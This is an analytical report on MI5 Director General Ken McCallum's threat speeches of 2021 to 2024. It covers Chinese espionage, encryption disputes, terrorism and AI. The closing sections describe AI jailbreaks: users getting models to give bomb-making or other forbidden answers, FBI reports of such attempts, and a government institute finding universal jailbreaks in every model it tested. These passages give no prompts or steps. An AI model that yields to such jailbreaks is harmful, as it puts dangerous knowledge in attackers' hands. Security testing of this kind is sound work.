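# Ken McCallum's MI5 threat speeches, 2021 to 2024: what they said about technology and AI

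## MI5's public threat speeches and the update of July 2021

MI5, formally the Security Service, is the UK's domestic intelligence agency. It investigates terrorism, foreign spying and other covert hostile activity inside the country, usually alongside the police. Its sister agencies MI6 and GCHQ handle foreign intelligence and the interception of communications. MI5 also gives security advice through the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which was called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) until 2023. This advisory arm began with sites such as power stations and now also advises universities and technology companies.

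Ken McCallum has been Director General of MI5 since April 2020. According to the government's biography, *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, he has a mathematics degree from the University of Glasgow and spent his first ten years in the service on terrorism related to Northern Ireland. He later led MI5's early cyber security work, took charge of counter-terrorism investigations around the 2012 London Olympics, and went on secondment to the business department to work on digital issues. The BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020) adds that from 2018 part of his work concerned new technology and AI. Unfamiliarity with the subject is therefore unlikely to explain why he said so little about it in his annual speeches.

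McCallum's predecessor, Parker (2017), was the first Director General to give a speech on camera, *Director General Andrew Parker*, which was mainly about terrorism. McCallum made such appearances part of a policy of openness. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*, McCallum (2021) justified this policy by saying that the public deserves to know what shapes MI5's priorities, that the threats now reach far more people than they once did, and that a service finds it easier to recruit when people know something about it. The speeches also serve as warnings. In the 2021 update, he told people in high-tech firms and advanced research that foreign spies were more interested in them than they might think.

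### The five speeches and what they are worth as evidence

Three of McCallum's five speeches between 2021 and 2024 were annual threat updates, in which the Director General publicly describes the threats MI5 sees. The second, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (McCallum, 2022), covered terrorism and the activities of Russia, China and Iran. He gave no annual update in 2023.

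He shared the other two platforms with foreign counterparts. In *Joint address by MI5 and FBI Heads*, McCallum and Wray (2022) spoke about China. It was the first time the heads of MI5 and the FBI had appeared together in public. Research Professional News' *Security agency’s work is increasingly focused on protecting UK research and innovation* reported that the event at Stanford University in October 2023 was the first public appearance of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warms of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit* reported his remarks there on AI. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, summarised the passage that mentions AI in the October 2024 update.

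| Date | Place and audience | AI in McCallum's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2021 | Thames House, MI5's London headquarters; filmed for the public | Not named |
| 6 July 2022 | Thames House, with the FBI; business and academic leaders | Named twice, as technology to protect |
| 16 November 2022 | Thames House; an invited audience | Not named |
| 17 October 2023 | Stanford University, California, with the Five Eyes; industry leaders and entrepreneurs | A possible aid to terrorists, and a source of deepfakes (realistic false video, sound or images) |
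| 8 October 2024 | Counter Terrorism Operations Centre, west London | Named once, as a tool MI5 uses to find threats in large amounts of information |

All five share a weakness as evidence, because MI5 decides what to disclose and outsiders can rarely check its figures. The speaker also tends to want something. In 2021, McCallum asked for a new law on foreign spying and for technology companies to change course.

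*Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing British daily the Morning Star, responded to the update of October 2024. McCallum had accused Russia and Iran of seeking mayhem on British streets, and the editorial complained that the evidence was, "of course, too sensitive to share". It cited MI6's false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a reason for distrust, and suggested that the speech was preparing the public for conflict with Russia and Iran.

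The objection is valid for MI5's unsupported figures, because newspapers don't add evidence by repeating them. But other parts of the speeches can be checked. For example, McCallum's 2021 account of Dean Morrice can be compared with the court's record. Morrice, a man from Somerset, had just been sentenced to eighteen years after his conviction for possessing explosives. He had also been trying to make a gun with a 3D printer.

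Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, also provide outside scrutiny of MI5. HuffPost UK's *MI5 Chief Warns Of Growing Far-Right Terror Threat* describes McCallum defending MI5 in October 2020 against the committee's charge that the agency had done too little about Russian interference in British democracy. But neither body exists to audit the numbers in a speech. Convictions are good evidence that a kind of threat exists but poor evidence of how common it is, so the public mostly has to rely on MI5's word about how common a threat is.

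### July 2021: stolen research, false approaches and online extremism

McCallum opened the 2021 update with what MI5 calls state threats, which are hostile covert acts by foreign governments, including spying, sabotage, interference, cyber-attack and attacks on people. His main point was that the victims were no longer just other governments. He described British universities whose discoveries foreign states had stolen or copied, and businesses that had lost an advantage built up over years. This could let a hostile state skip years of research that someone else had paid for. He said it was happening "at scale", but named no university or firm and did not estimate the losses.

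McCallum gave one specific figure in this part of the speech, on recruitment. MI5 had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies to people across the UK on professional networking sites. He did not say how many people answered, how many gave anything away, or what period the count covered. He used the figure to promote "Think Before You Link", a campaign that teaches people to be wary of such contacts, and referred researchers to CPNI's "Trusted Research" guidance.

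In October 2023, City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* reported McCallum saying that agents linked to China had contacted more than 20,000 people in the UK. The apparent doubling since 2021 is only a rough guide, because one person can receive several approaches and the 2021 count covered foreign spies in general.

In 2021 McCallum was reluctant to talk about countries at all and wanted attention on the response. He named Russia, China and Iran together, late in the passage, because leaving them out would have looked like "ducking the question". SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Releases Annual Threat Report* (2021) described the update as almost a copy of American threat warnings, except that it did not concentrate on China, as US officials were by then doing. A year later, McCallum singled out China as the main source of technology theft.

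McCallum's example of a cyber-attack was ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. He said such attacks could bring down anything from a national institution to a local hospital, and could cost lives where they hit health care. He was more careful about false information than many politicians were at the time. He separated misinformation, which people may spread without knowing it is wrong, from disinformation that foreign spies craft on purpose, and said that most of what circulates is not the work of spies. He said MI5's job was to expose the most damaging foreign material, but the larger defence had to come from alert readers and an independent press. His evidence that foreign campaigns work was indirect, since he argued that states would not pay for them unless they believed they got some benefit. That is a reasonable inference about what those states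 believe, but it does not establish whether the campaigns change anyone's mind.

McCallum argued that hostile states will keep accessing British data, cultivating people who do not yet know whom they are dealing with, and spreading divisive falsehoods as long as doing so takes little money or effort. MI5 and its partners could go after the sources of these threats, but the country also had to become a harder target, partly by changing the law. The main espionage statute dated from 1911, and being an undeclared foreign intelligence agent in the UK was not then a crime.

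The internet was just as central to his account of terrorism. In April 2020, MI5 had taken over the lead from the police on extreme right-wing terrorism, its category for terrorism driven by racist or far-right ideology. By July 2021, this category accounted for one in five of MI5's counter-terrorism investigations in Great Britain, and for 10 of the 29 attack plots that MI5 and the police had stopped at a late stage over the previous four years. Islamist extremist terrorism remained MI5's largest area of work.

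Nine months earlier, the BBC had reported that 8 of 27 plots were extreme right-wing. If both counts start from the same date, the two plots added since then were also extreme right-wing. That fits McCallum's description of a growing threat, but two plots are weak evidence of a trend.

McCallum described a movement with many teenagers in it, some young enough that the authorities had to consider child protection as well as public safety. He gave no figure for them, though he did in later speeches. Many had an obsessive interest in weapons. The setting was always online, in what he called "extremist echo chambers", where thousands of people traded hatred and claimed violent intentions to each other. Most would never act, and MI5 and the police had to work out which few might from fragments that were often misleading or exaggerated. Time spent on one suspect also left less for others. McCallum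 said this called for new expertise, sources and methods, but did not describe the methods.

McCallum had talked about AI the previous October, at his first press briefing as Director General, but only as something useful to MI5. HuffPost UK quoted him on software that watches camera footage of a closed door and alerts an officer when it opens, and on machine learning that picks out pictures of guns or Islamic State flags from a suspect's laptops and phones. The BBC explained that speed mattered because police can hold a terrorism suspect for 14 days, and the seized devices often contain terabytes of data. McCallum also said that large companies now make a business of predicting human behaviour, and thought that some of their methods could help MI5 understand the small minority of people it worries about.

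Accounts of the briefing differ on whether MI5 was already using AI for these tasks. HuffPost UK wrote of growing use, while Police Professional's *Terrorists look for different targets as coronavirus cuts crowds* (2020) reported that MI5 was still considering it. McCallum was thinking about AI well before July 2021, and the sorting problem he described in the update is the kind of work he had wanted machines to do. In the update he promised only that he would "likely say more on science and technology" in the months ahead, calling it central to MI5's edge and a source of new weaknesses in society.

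### The encryption dispute, 2021 to 2026

McCallum did discuss end-to-end encryption at length in 2021. It lets only the sender and the receiver read a message, so the company carrying the message cannot hand over its content. Facebook, the owner of WhatsApp, was planning to extend such encryption, and McCallum called the plan, as proposed, a gift to terrorists and child abusers. He used the phrase "free pass" in other remarks, reported in The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *MI5 chief warns Facebook encryption gives ‘free pass’ to suspects*.

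Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, had called governments' objections "Orwellian" and compared them to a demand for video cameras in every living room. McCallum said the word would be fair if governments were asking for that. But if someone were using a living room to build a bomb, he said, MI5 would apply to a Secretary of State and a senior judge for a warrant, and would have to show that watching that one room was necessary and proportionate. He wanted the same rule for "virtual living rooms", so that MI5 could ask the company for the relevant content once it had a signed warrant. He said that he supported strong encryption and privacy for the population, and that the dispute was only about the few people whom MI5 had strong grounds to suspect of planning grave crimes. He rejected the term "back door" for this access, saying, "If you must pick a door, it's the front door."

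This answers the charge of mass surveillance well, but it is much weaker against the technical objection about what a company has to build before any warrant can work. Officers can put a microphone in one house without affecting any other. With end-to-end encryption, the company has no key to give them, so it can obey a warrant against one user only if it has already designed the service to let someone else in for every user. Someone could then steal or misuse that means of access and get in without a judge's approval. The Strategist's *Curbing the threats to encryption* notes that decades of research have produced no known way to let the police in without undermining the protection. In April 2023, Cathcart and the heads of other messaging services wrote in *An open letter* (Hodgson, Linton and colleagues, 2023) that a global service cannot weaken its security to suit one government.

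McCallum replied in 2021 that the companies had "solved harder problems, when they really want to", but he proposed no design of his own. The Salt Typhoon operation, which came to light in 2024, has since given his critics an imperfect example. Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks and exploited access systems that US law requires for police wiretaps. Tech Policy Press' *The FBI Wants You to Know It Has Not Changed Its Position* says the operation demonstrates the danger, but concedes that it is unclear whether those systems were the main way in or the main target.

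By 2025 the dispute had moved from Facebook's messaging to Apple's cloud storage. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to make sure its systems can carry out surveillance warrants. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that applies end-to-end encryption to files and backups in iCloud. *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), from the British information policy think tank FIPR, described a blanket order covering Apple's users worldwide. Apple declined to build the access and on 24 February closed the feature to new users in the UK.

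The US government objected on behalf of American users, and in August 2025 its Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Within weeks, reports emerged of another order. The American digital rights group EFF (2025) said the new demand was no better, even though it reportedly applied only to British users.

Apple and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Throughout, the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges confirmed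 the government had given Apple a notice, and found that saying so would tell adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. They did not decide whether the notice is lawful. According to the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

The government's response to the ruling closely resembled McCallum's 2021 argument. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different. According to the government, the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. But Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on users' devices, where Apple cannot reach them. To maintain its ability to help, Apple has to withhold the feature from everyone the notice covers, including the great majority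 whom no judge would name in a warrant.

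## The two speeches of 2022: China, British technology and AI as a target

McCallum devoted his speech of 6 July 2022 to China, having avoided building his 2021 speech around any one country. He spoke to an audience of business and academic leaders before handing over to FBI Director Christopher Wray. He called the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) the "most game-changing challenge" that MI5 faced. He said the Party was running a planned campaign that would last for decades, unlike the lone terrorists who took up much of the service's time and acted quickly and unpredictably.

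McCallum told his listeners that most of what the Party wanted belonged to them, not MI5, including their expertise, technology, research and commercial advantage. Wray was blunter. Hong Kong Free Press' *MI5 FBI chiefs warn over China in rare joint address* (2022) quotes him as saying that China meant to steal their technology and use it to "undercut your business and dominate your market".

McCallum named AI twice. Early on, he told anyone working in "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development" that their know-how probably interested the CCP. Later he said that some of the business deals the government was reviewing on security grounds involved military technology, advanced materials, or "data and AI". Both times, AI was one item in a list of valuable things that Britain has and China may want. He did not mention AI as a weapon or as a tool for spies, hackers or propagandists.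 The omission is less surprising than it looks now, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

McCallum used China's own public statements to show its motive. He quoted President Xi Jinping as saying that, in core technologies where China could not otherwise catch up with the West by 2050, it "must research asymmetrical steps to catch up and overtake". He also cited Made in China 2025, a published industrial plan. But many governments want to lead in technology, and that ambition is not evidence of theft, so the case against China depended on McCallum's examples.

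### How British technology is lost

McCallum's example of covert theft was Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its civilian intelligence service. In late 2021 an American court convicted Xu of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets from the US aviation industry, and in November 2022 it sentenced him to 20 years in prison. According to McCallum and Wray, Xu belonged to an active MSS network that also targeted aerospace companies in Europe, and MI5 worked with the British targets to limit the harm until the FBI could act. This is the best-supported example in the speech because prosecutors had to prove their case in court, though the British part still depends on MI5's account.

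The Smith's Harlow case involved a business deal, not spies. In 2017 the British precision engineering firm agreed to make three technology transfers to a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace. Futures paid £3 million for the first, which covered quality control procedures and training courses. Smith's Harlow then shared more of its valuable intellectual property, Futures abandoned the deal, and in 2020 the British firm went into administration, a form of insolvency. Its chairman said that the Chinese side had what it wanted and "didn't need the shell of Smith's".

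McCallum used the case to show that a company can lose its technology through an ordinary contract. The case is weaker evidence of a campaign by the Chinese state, because he did not say anyone in the Party or government had directed Futures. He told only the British side of a commercial dispute, and 2020 was a very bad year for aerospace suppliers. But a firm that hands over its know-how in stages, and depends on a single buyer to keep paying, is taking a serious risk whether or not a government backs the buyer.

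McCallum described restrictions on university research in the US and Britain. In 2020 the US had stopped issuing new visas in certain fields to researchers from universities run by China's military, the People's Liberation Army. Britain had tightened its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign students and researchers before they work on sensitive subjects, and more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left the country. He did not say that any of them had stolen anything. He put the number of Chinese students at British universities at almost 150,000, so about one had left for every 3,000.

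His 2021 speech had cited over 10,000 disguised approaches on professional networking sites. This time he described how one such approach developed. A British aviation expert heard from a company online, went through what looked like a normal recruitment process, and received an attractive job offer. He travelled to China twice, where his hosts wined and dined him. They then asked him for detailed technical information about military aircraft, and paid him for it. Chinese intelligence officers ran the company. McCallum said MI5 stepped in at that point, but he did not say how much the man had already disclosed or whether he faced any penalty.

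Other people had passed on information through contacts that looked academic. In Germany, a retired political scientist and his wife, who ran a foreign policy think tank, had given information to Chinese intelligence for almost ten years. An Estonian court had convicted a NATO maritime scientist whose handlers claimed to work for a think tank.

McCallum said less about cyber-attacks, which he left mostly to Wray. He mentioned three hacking groups that the British government had linked to the MSS, and said that over the previous year Britain had shared intelligence with 37 countries to help them defend themselves. He added that Britain had disrupted a sophisticated threat to important aerospace companies in May 2022.

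Four of these examples involve aerospace or aviation: Xu, Smith's Harlow, the recruited expert and the cyber-attack of May 2022. None of them concerns AI. McCallum offered no case of anyone taking AI research or software from a British organisation, though he gave good reason to think that China was after advanced technology, and it was sensible to expect that to include AI.

He also said that MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018, but gave neither number. Part of the increase must have come from MI5 looking harder, since he described its earlier effort as "constrained" and said that it had since more than doubled. A year later, the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC China Press Release* (2023) complained that until recently the intelligence agencies had not recognised that countering Chinese interference in Britain was their responsibility,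 and that the terrorist threat had drawn resources away. The sevenfold rise is therefore good evidence that MI5's priorities had changed, but it gives little idea of how much Chinese spying had grown.

### Investment screening, a new law and security advice

McCallum did not think MI5 could solve the problem through investigations alone. He said that enlarging the agencies enough to deal with all of this activity would be unaffordable, and "wildly disproportionate" in a free country. He put more weight on making British organisations harder to exploit.

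One new defence was the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022. It allows ministers to examine investments and takeovers, and to block them or attach conditions if they see a risk to national security. When the Act took effect, AI was one of 17 sectors in which buyers had to notify the government before completing certain deals. Ministers can also review some purchases of assets, including intellectual property, so the Act could apply to an arrangement like the one Smith's Harlow made. It offers much less protection when a researcher gives away results or an engineer takes a consulting job.

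The National Security Bill, then before Parliament, focused more on people's conduct than on business deals. McCallum wanted it to replace espionage laws that concentrated on government secrets, and told the audience that it would also protect their intellectual property and research. The bill became the National Security Act in 2023. The Act made it a specific crime to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, and created offences of assisting a foreign intelligence service and accepting a material benefit from one.

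The rest of the speech was advice. Alongside Trusted Research, CPNI offered technology start-ups guidance called Secure Innovation. McCallum ended by asking whether a company's board ever discussed these risks, or left them to a security department that nobody called until something went wrong. He also asked whether the organisation knew which of its "crown jewels" would compromise its future if stolen, and whether it had checked where its funding came from, who its partners were and how safe its supply chain was.

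Organisations were free to ignore this advice. McCallum admitted that no guidance could fit every situation, and he encouraged people to contact MI5's advisers before they had a problem. He reported that an app for the "Think Before You Link" campaign, released that May, had already produced more than 100 new intelligence leads. CPNI wanted to reach ten times as many organisations as it did then.

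### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

A warning that China gathers information through students, academics and business contacts can easily make every Chinese researcher look like a possible spy. In February 2022, less than five months before the joint address, the US Justice Department ended the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions for economic espionage and related offences. Critics had said that the programme treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects, and several of its cases against academics had collapsed.

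Near the start of his speech, McCallum said he was talking about the CCP and certain parts of the Chinese state, not Chinese people. He welcomed the contribution of people of Chinese origin to British life, and said that having Chinese students in Britain was in almost all cases good for them and for the country. He did not want Britain to cut itself off from China. He added that if an authoritarian Party accused him of "Sinophobia", he trusted his listeners would "see the irony".

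That is a fair reply to the Party, but it is less help to a Chinese scientist in Manchester whose colleagues have become wary, since that person's complaint has nothing to do with the CCP. Later in the speech McCallum mentioned the "thousand grains of sand" strategy, the idea that China collects small pieces of information from a great many people. A university that takes this seriously but cannot tell who is involved may end up treating nationality as a warning sign. His practical advice about funding, partners and access was a better safeguard, because universities can check those for every project, regardless of the researcher's nationality.

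The Chinese government denies that it spies in the way MI5 describes. In 2026 its embassy in London called one MI5 warning "imaginary and purely fabricated" and a Five Eyes warning "malicious slander", according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The embassy also accused British intelligence of undermining educational exchanges and research co-operation. A denial this broad is hard to reconcile with Xu's conviction. It carries more weight against claims that rest only on secret intelligence, because outsiders cannot check them.

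### November 2022: an update without AI

McCallum returned to Thames House on 16 November 2022 to give his annual update, in which he did not mention AI by name. The closest he came was a short passage on getting and analysing data, which mentioned a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

Stolen technology also took up less of the speech. McCallum summarised the July warning in a few sentences and then turned to how the Chinese authorities treated people. He said they monitored and intimidated Chinese communities abroad, and in some cases forced people to return to China. A pro-democracy protester had apparently been attacked recently outside the Chinese consulate in Manchester. China was also cultivating British politicians, some very early in their careers, so that they would gradually come to feel indebted.

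McCallum compared the three main hostile states to football teams, and admitted the metaphor was imperfect. Russia "thinks nothing of throwing an elbow in the face". But Britain and its allies had got some of its players sent off, a reference to the expulsion of more than 600 Russian officials from Europe that year, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. He said China was trying to rewrite the rulebook, buy the league and recruit Britain's coaching staff. Iran would let people support only one team and was ready to use violence against anyone who disagreed. The three might also lend each other players, and Iran was already supplying Russia with drones for use in Ukraine.

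The comparison explains quite well why he treated China as the bigger long-term problem. Buying the league and hiring the coaches correspond to the investments and recruitment he had described in July, and both can go on for years without anyone noticing anything wrong. A slow danger is harder to put in a headline, though, and the BBC's *Iran organised 10 kidnap and death plots, MI5 says* (2022) led with his disclosure that MI5 had seen at least ten Iranian threats since January to kidnap or kill people in Britain.

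McCallum said MI5 and the police had stopped 37 late-stage terrorist attack plots since the start of 2017, eight of them since his previous update. About three quarters of the terrorist caseload was Islamist. The remaining quarter was extreme right-wing, compared with the one in five investigations he had reported in 2021.

The extreme right had also shifted from groups that met in person, such as the neo-Nazi organisation National Action, to a "diffuse online threat". People could find extremist spaces from their bedrooms, meet others there and become more radical, while influencers around the world fed their grievances and spread conspiracy theories. This is harder for MI5 to deal with than an organisation that holds meetings and that an informer can join, because someone who picks up ideas from several websites and tells nobody about a plan leaves much less to find.

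McCallum also reported more attempts to get weapons, especially firearms, including homemade and 3D-printed ones. He said many of these people wanted weapons for their own sake, long before they had a target in mind. MI5 and the police therefore had to step in when it was still unclear whether the person would ever attack anyone.

Raffaello Pantucci, a terrorism researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, tried to check the eight plots against public reports. He could find only six, he wrote in RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*. He complained that MI5 had never clearly defined a late-stage plot and that its reporting was becoming more opaque. Three of the six plots appeared to draw on Islamic State, and three had extreme right-wing elements. Two of the right-wing cases involved people aged 38 to 59 who wanted to attack 5G phone masts,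 which suggests the influence of conspiracy theories. Everyone in the other four cases was a teenager.

Pantucci doubted that the teenagers were as dangerous as their numbers suggested. The police were arresting more of them, but few had carried out attacks. The last teenage attacker inspired by Islamic State that he could find had tried to bomb a London underground train in September 2017. The right-wing attackers of recent years had mostly been older men, including the 66-year-old who firebombed a migrant centre in Dover weeks before the speech. But the police may have stopped the teenagers in time, and Pantucci himself said that the sample of six cases was too small for firm conclusions.

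He took 3D-printed weapons more seriously. Guns are hard to get in Britain, making bombs takes practice, and knives limit how many people an attacker can kill. A printer could remove the difficulty of getting a gun, though he thought it unclear whether the people making such weapons meant to use them or just collect them.

### What happened after the warnings about China

British courts were slow to provide the kind of confirmation that Xu's trial had provided in the US. Prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, with spying for China under a 1911 law. Both denied the charges. In September 2025 the prosecutors dropped the case. According to the news agency UNB, they said the government had declined to testify on whether China was a national security threat at the time of the alleged offences. The alleged offences ran from the end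 of 2021 to early 2023, a period that included both of McCallum's 2022 speeches. His public description of China as a game-changing challenge could not replace government evidence in court.

A few weeks after the collapse, reporters asked McCallum about China. He answered that Chinese state actors threaten Britain's national security "every day" and that their activities include stealing technology secrets, according to PBS's *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat as officials trade blame*.

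The first convictions came on 7 May 2026, when an Old Bailey jury found Bill Yuen and Peter Wai guilty of assisting a foreign intelligence service by a majority of ten to two, according to JURIST's *UK court imprisons two men for spying on Hong Kong dissidents* (2026). Yuen, a retired Hong Kong police superintendent, was the office manager of the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office in London. Wai, a British Border Force officer, searched immigration records for him. The Crown Prosecution Service said the men had also found out where dissidents lived and what cars they drove. The jury could not agree on a further charge of foreign interference.

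The jury also convicted Wai of misconduct in public office. He received ten years in prison and Yuen received eight. The Chinese embassy called the case a political farce, according to ABC News' *UK border official and former Hong Kong cop jailed for spying* (2026). In his October 2026 speech, McCallum called these the "first ever convictions for national security offences" linked to Beijing, according to Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026).

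The case strongly supports what McCallum had said in November 2022 about the intimidation of Chinese communities. It also fits a remark in the joint address about Operation Fox Hunt, China's programme for bringing back people who have fled abroad. The judge's *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks* (Cheema Grubb, 2026) describe how the men pursued a woman living in Yorkshire whose former employer accused her of fraud. Someone had reported the accusation to the Fox Hunt team in China.

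But neither man had stolen any technology. If these were the first convictions of their kind, then until May 2026 no British court had convicted anyone of a national security offence for passing technology to China. It may still have been happening, because the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service applies only to conduct from 20 December 2023, MI5 often prefers to break up an operation quietly, and a deal like the one Smith's Harlow made may break no law. Still, British courts have tested the warning that took up most of the July 2022 speech less than the warning about dissidents.

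MI5's alerts have continued to describe the methods McCallum set out. In November 2025 it told MPs, peers and parliamentary staff that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access to sensitive information, according to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that Chinese spies were using online job platforms for the same purpose.

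The alert most relevant to AI came on 30 September 2026. MI5 announced that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to projects funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. It said the institute existed mainly to fund research that improves the MSS's ability to spy. The topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications, and steganography (hiding information inside other material). *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes MI5 as saying that some of the academics may not have known the institute was funding the Chinese project they worked on.

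This concerns AI much more directly than anything in the joint address, and the danger is different. In July 2022 McCallum worried that China would take British know-how, including AI, and use it to get ahead. In 2026 MI5 said that British academics had helped with AI research that would make Chinese spies better at their work. Nobody had to steal anything, because the academics were taking part in what most of them probably saw as normal scientific collaboration. The claim depends on MI5's intelligence about who controls the institute. The embassy denies it, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

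The alert also changed the legal position of anyone who continues to work with the institute. A person can commit the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service without knowing it, if they ought reasonably to have known. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that academics who work with the institute can hardly claim they couldn't have known, now that MI5 has published the connection. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to university heads asking them to make sure their staff ended all such arrangements.

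Universities may find this difficult. Trusted Research had been available since 2019, yet more than 100 academics had still taken part in these projects. David Kernohan, who wrote the Wonkhe article, suspected that MI5 went public because its usual quiet conversations with university leaders had not worked enough. He also noted that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations. Even with one, it would be very hard to trace the original source of a foreign partner's money, so a university could follow MI5's advice carefully and still not find out who was paying.

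## October 2023 at Stanford: AI as a tool for terrorists and hostile states

On 17 October 2023, McCallum appeared at Stanford University with the heads of the American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand domestic security services. It was the first time the five had spoken together in public. The FBI and the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, hosted the event, and Condoleezza Rice, a former US Secretary of State, asked the questions. The five chiefs also held a closed session with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors.

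The event was about protecting innovation, mainly from China. In the prepared statement published in NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, McCallum said that states leading in fields such as AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures". As in July 2022, he treated AI as a valuable technology that Britain could lose. His warnings about bombs, jailbreaks and deepfakes came in answers to journalists.

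### Covert activity against universities and start-ups

McCallum described "massive amounts" of covert foreign activity aimed at academic research and start-ups in emerging technologies, Research Professional News reported. The BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, which drew on an interview with him, gives the details. Over the previous year, MI5 had seen more than 20 cases of Chinese companies considering or trying to acquire sensitive British technology through investments and other arrangements that hid China's full role. At least two companies had tried to avoid legally required scrutiny. MI5 believed another had acquired research data stolen from a top British university, and suspected attempts to get round the management controls at two more institutions. MI5 and its allies had also disrupted the purchase of a technology company linked to British military supply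 chains.

This was much more specific than his 2021 remark that theft was happening "at scale", but he still named no company or university. The count of 20 includes companies that had only considered acting, so it is a poor measure of how much technology Britain lost.

McCallum also told the BBC that more than 20,000 people had been contacted covertly online, twice the 2021 count. The newer figure appears to be a running total, so it does not show how many approaches took place in 2023. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, because MI5 had spent two years asking people to look out for such contacts.

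The five agencies used the event to launch shared advice for technology companies. Its five principles tell a company to:

- know who might want its technology
- make someone responsible for managing security risks
- build security into its products
- check its investors, suppliers and collaborators
- think again about the risks when it enters new markets or takes on more staff

In Britain, NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, updated Secure Innovation, the guidance for start-ups that McCallum had promoted in 2022. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Warn Deep Tech Start-Ups Against Nation-State Threats* (2023), the new version included a free quick guide for people with little security expertise and covered investments, supply chains, travel, IT networks and cloud computing. LBC's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal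 secrets* (2023) reported a warning that entrepreneurs can sign contracts that permanently move their intellectual property abroad. Something very similar had happened to Smith's Harlow.

McCallum said on stage that making the average start-up as hard to spy on as MI5 would be "a false victory", because it would stifle the openness that the advice was supposed to protect. He cited a survey in which 84% of the universities that had received the Trusted Research guidance said they had changed how they made decisions.

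A year after Stanford, the agencies extended Secure Innovation to all five countries. By then more than 500 British technology companies had used it to draw up a security action plan, according to the NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*. MI5 had been trying to warn tens of thousands of businesses, so most of them had probably not drawn up such a plan.

### AI on stage and in answers to journalists

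Rice asked the chiefs which technologies their adversaries wanted and how they might misuse them. Wray said AI could already help people find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them, and imitate a child's voice in a fake kidnapping. McCallum was more guarded, and said there was a limit to how far he wanted to "give good ideas to bad people". According to the Hoover Institution's transcript (2023), he said the agencies worried that AI would give both sophisticated and unsophisticated adversaries "new access to dangerous knowledge", potentially sooner than people might think.

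He then described how AI helps MI5. The service collects thousands of hours of audio, some of it from tiny hidden microphones. AI can translate the audio into the language an officer needs, make it searchable and pick out possible clues.

McCallum went further with journalists. Counter Terror Business quoted him as saying that the risks of AI included "enabling terrorism", and he gave the examples of helping people build bombs and spread propaganda. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also use separate systems to monitor conversations. McCallum argued that nobody should assume these safeguards are impregnable, since people may "jailbreak" a model, or get it to give answers the safeguards are meant to block. This is possible because a model may still contain the information it refuses to give.

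Only Wray described something that had already happened. He said the FBI had seen people use AI to get around safeguards and search for how to build a bomb, or to disguise such searches. He did not say whether any of them had obtained instructions that worked. McCallum gave no example of a terrorist who had benefited from AI.

His remarks on deepfakes were also about what might happen. He said the technology had become much more sophisticated and could cause "confusion and dissension and chaos". He stressed that a range of people might use it to influence public opinion, not only hostile intelligence services. He told the BBC that AI, combined with the data China had collected, could make interference in politics far more effective, but he did not point to an election where this had happened. Two years later, according to Insurance Journal (2025), he said that terrorists were already using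 AI for propaganda and that states were using it to manipulate elections.

### How well AI safeguards resist misuse

The UK government's AI Security Institute began testing advanced models in November 2023, the month after McCallum spoke. Its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the AI company forbids. In December 2025, the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. McCallum was right that the safeguards were not impregnable.

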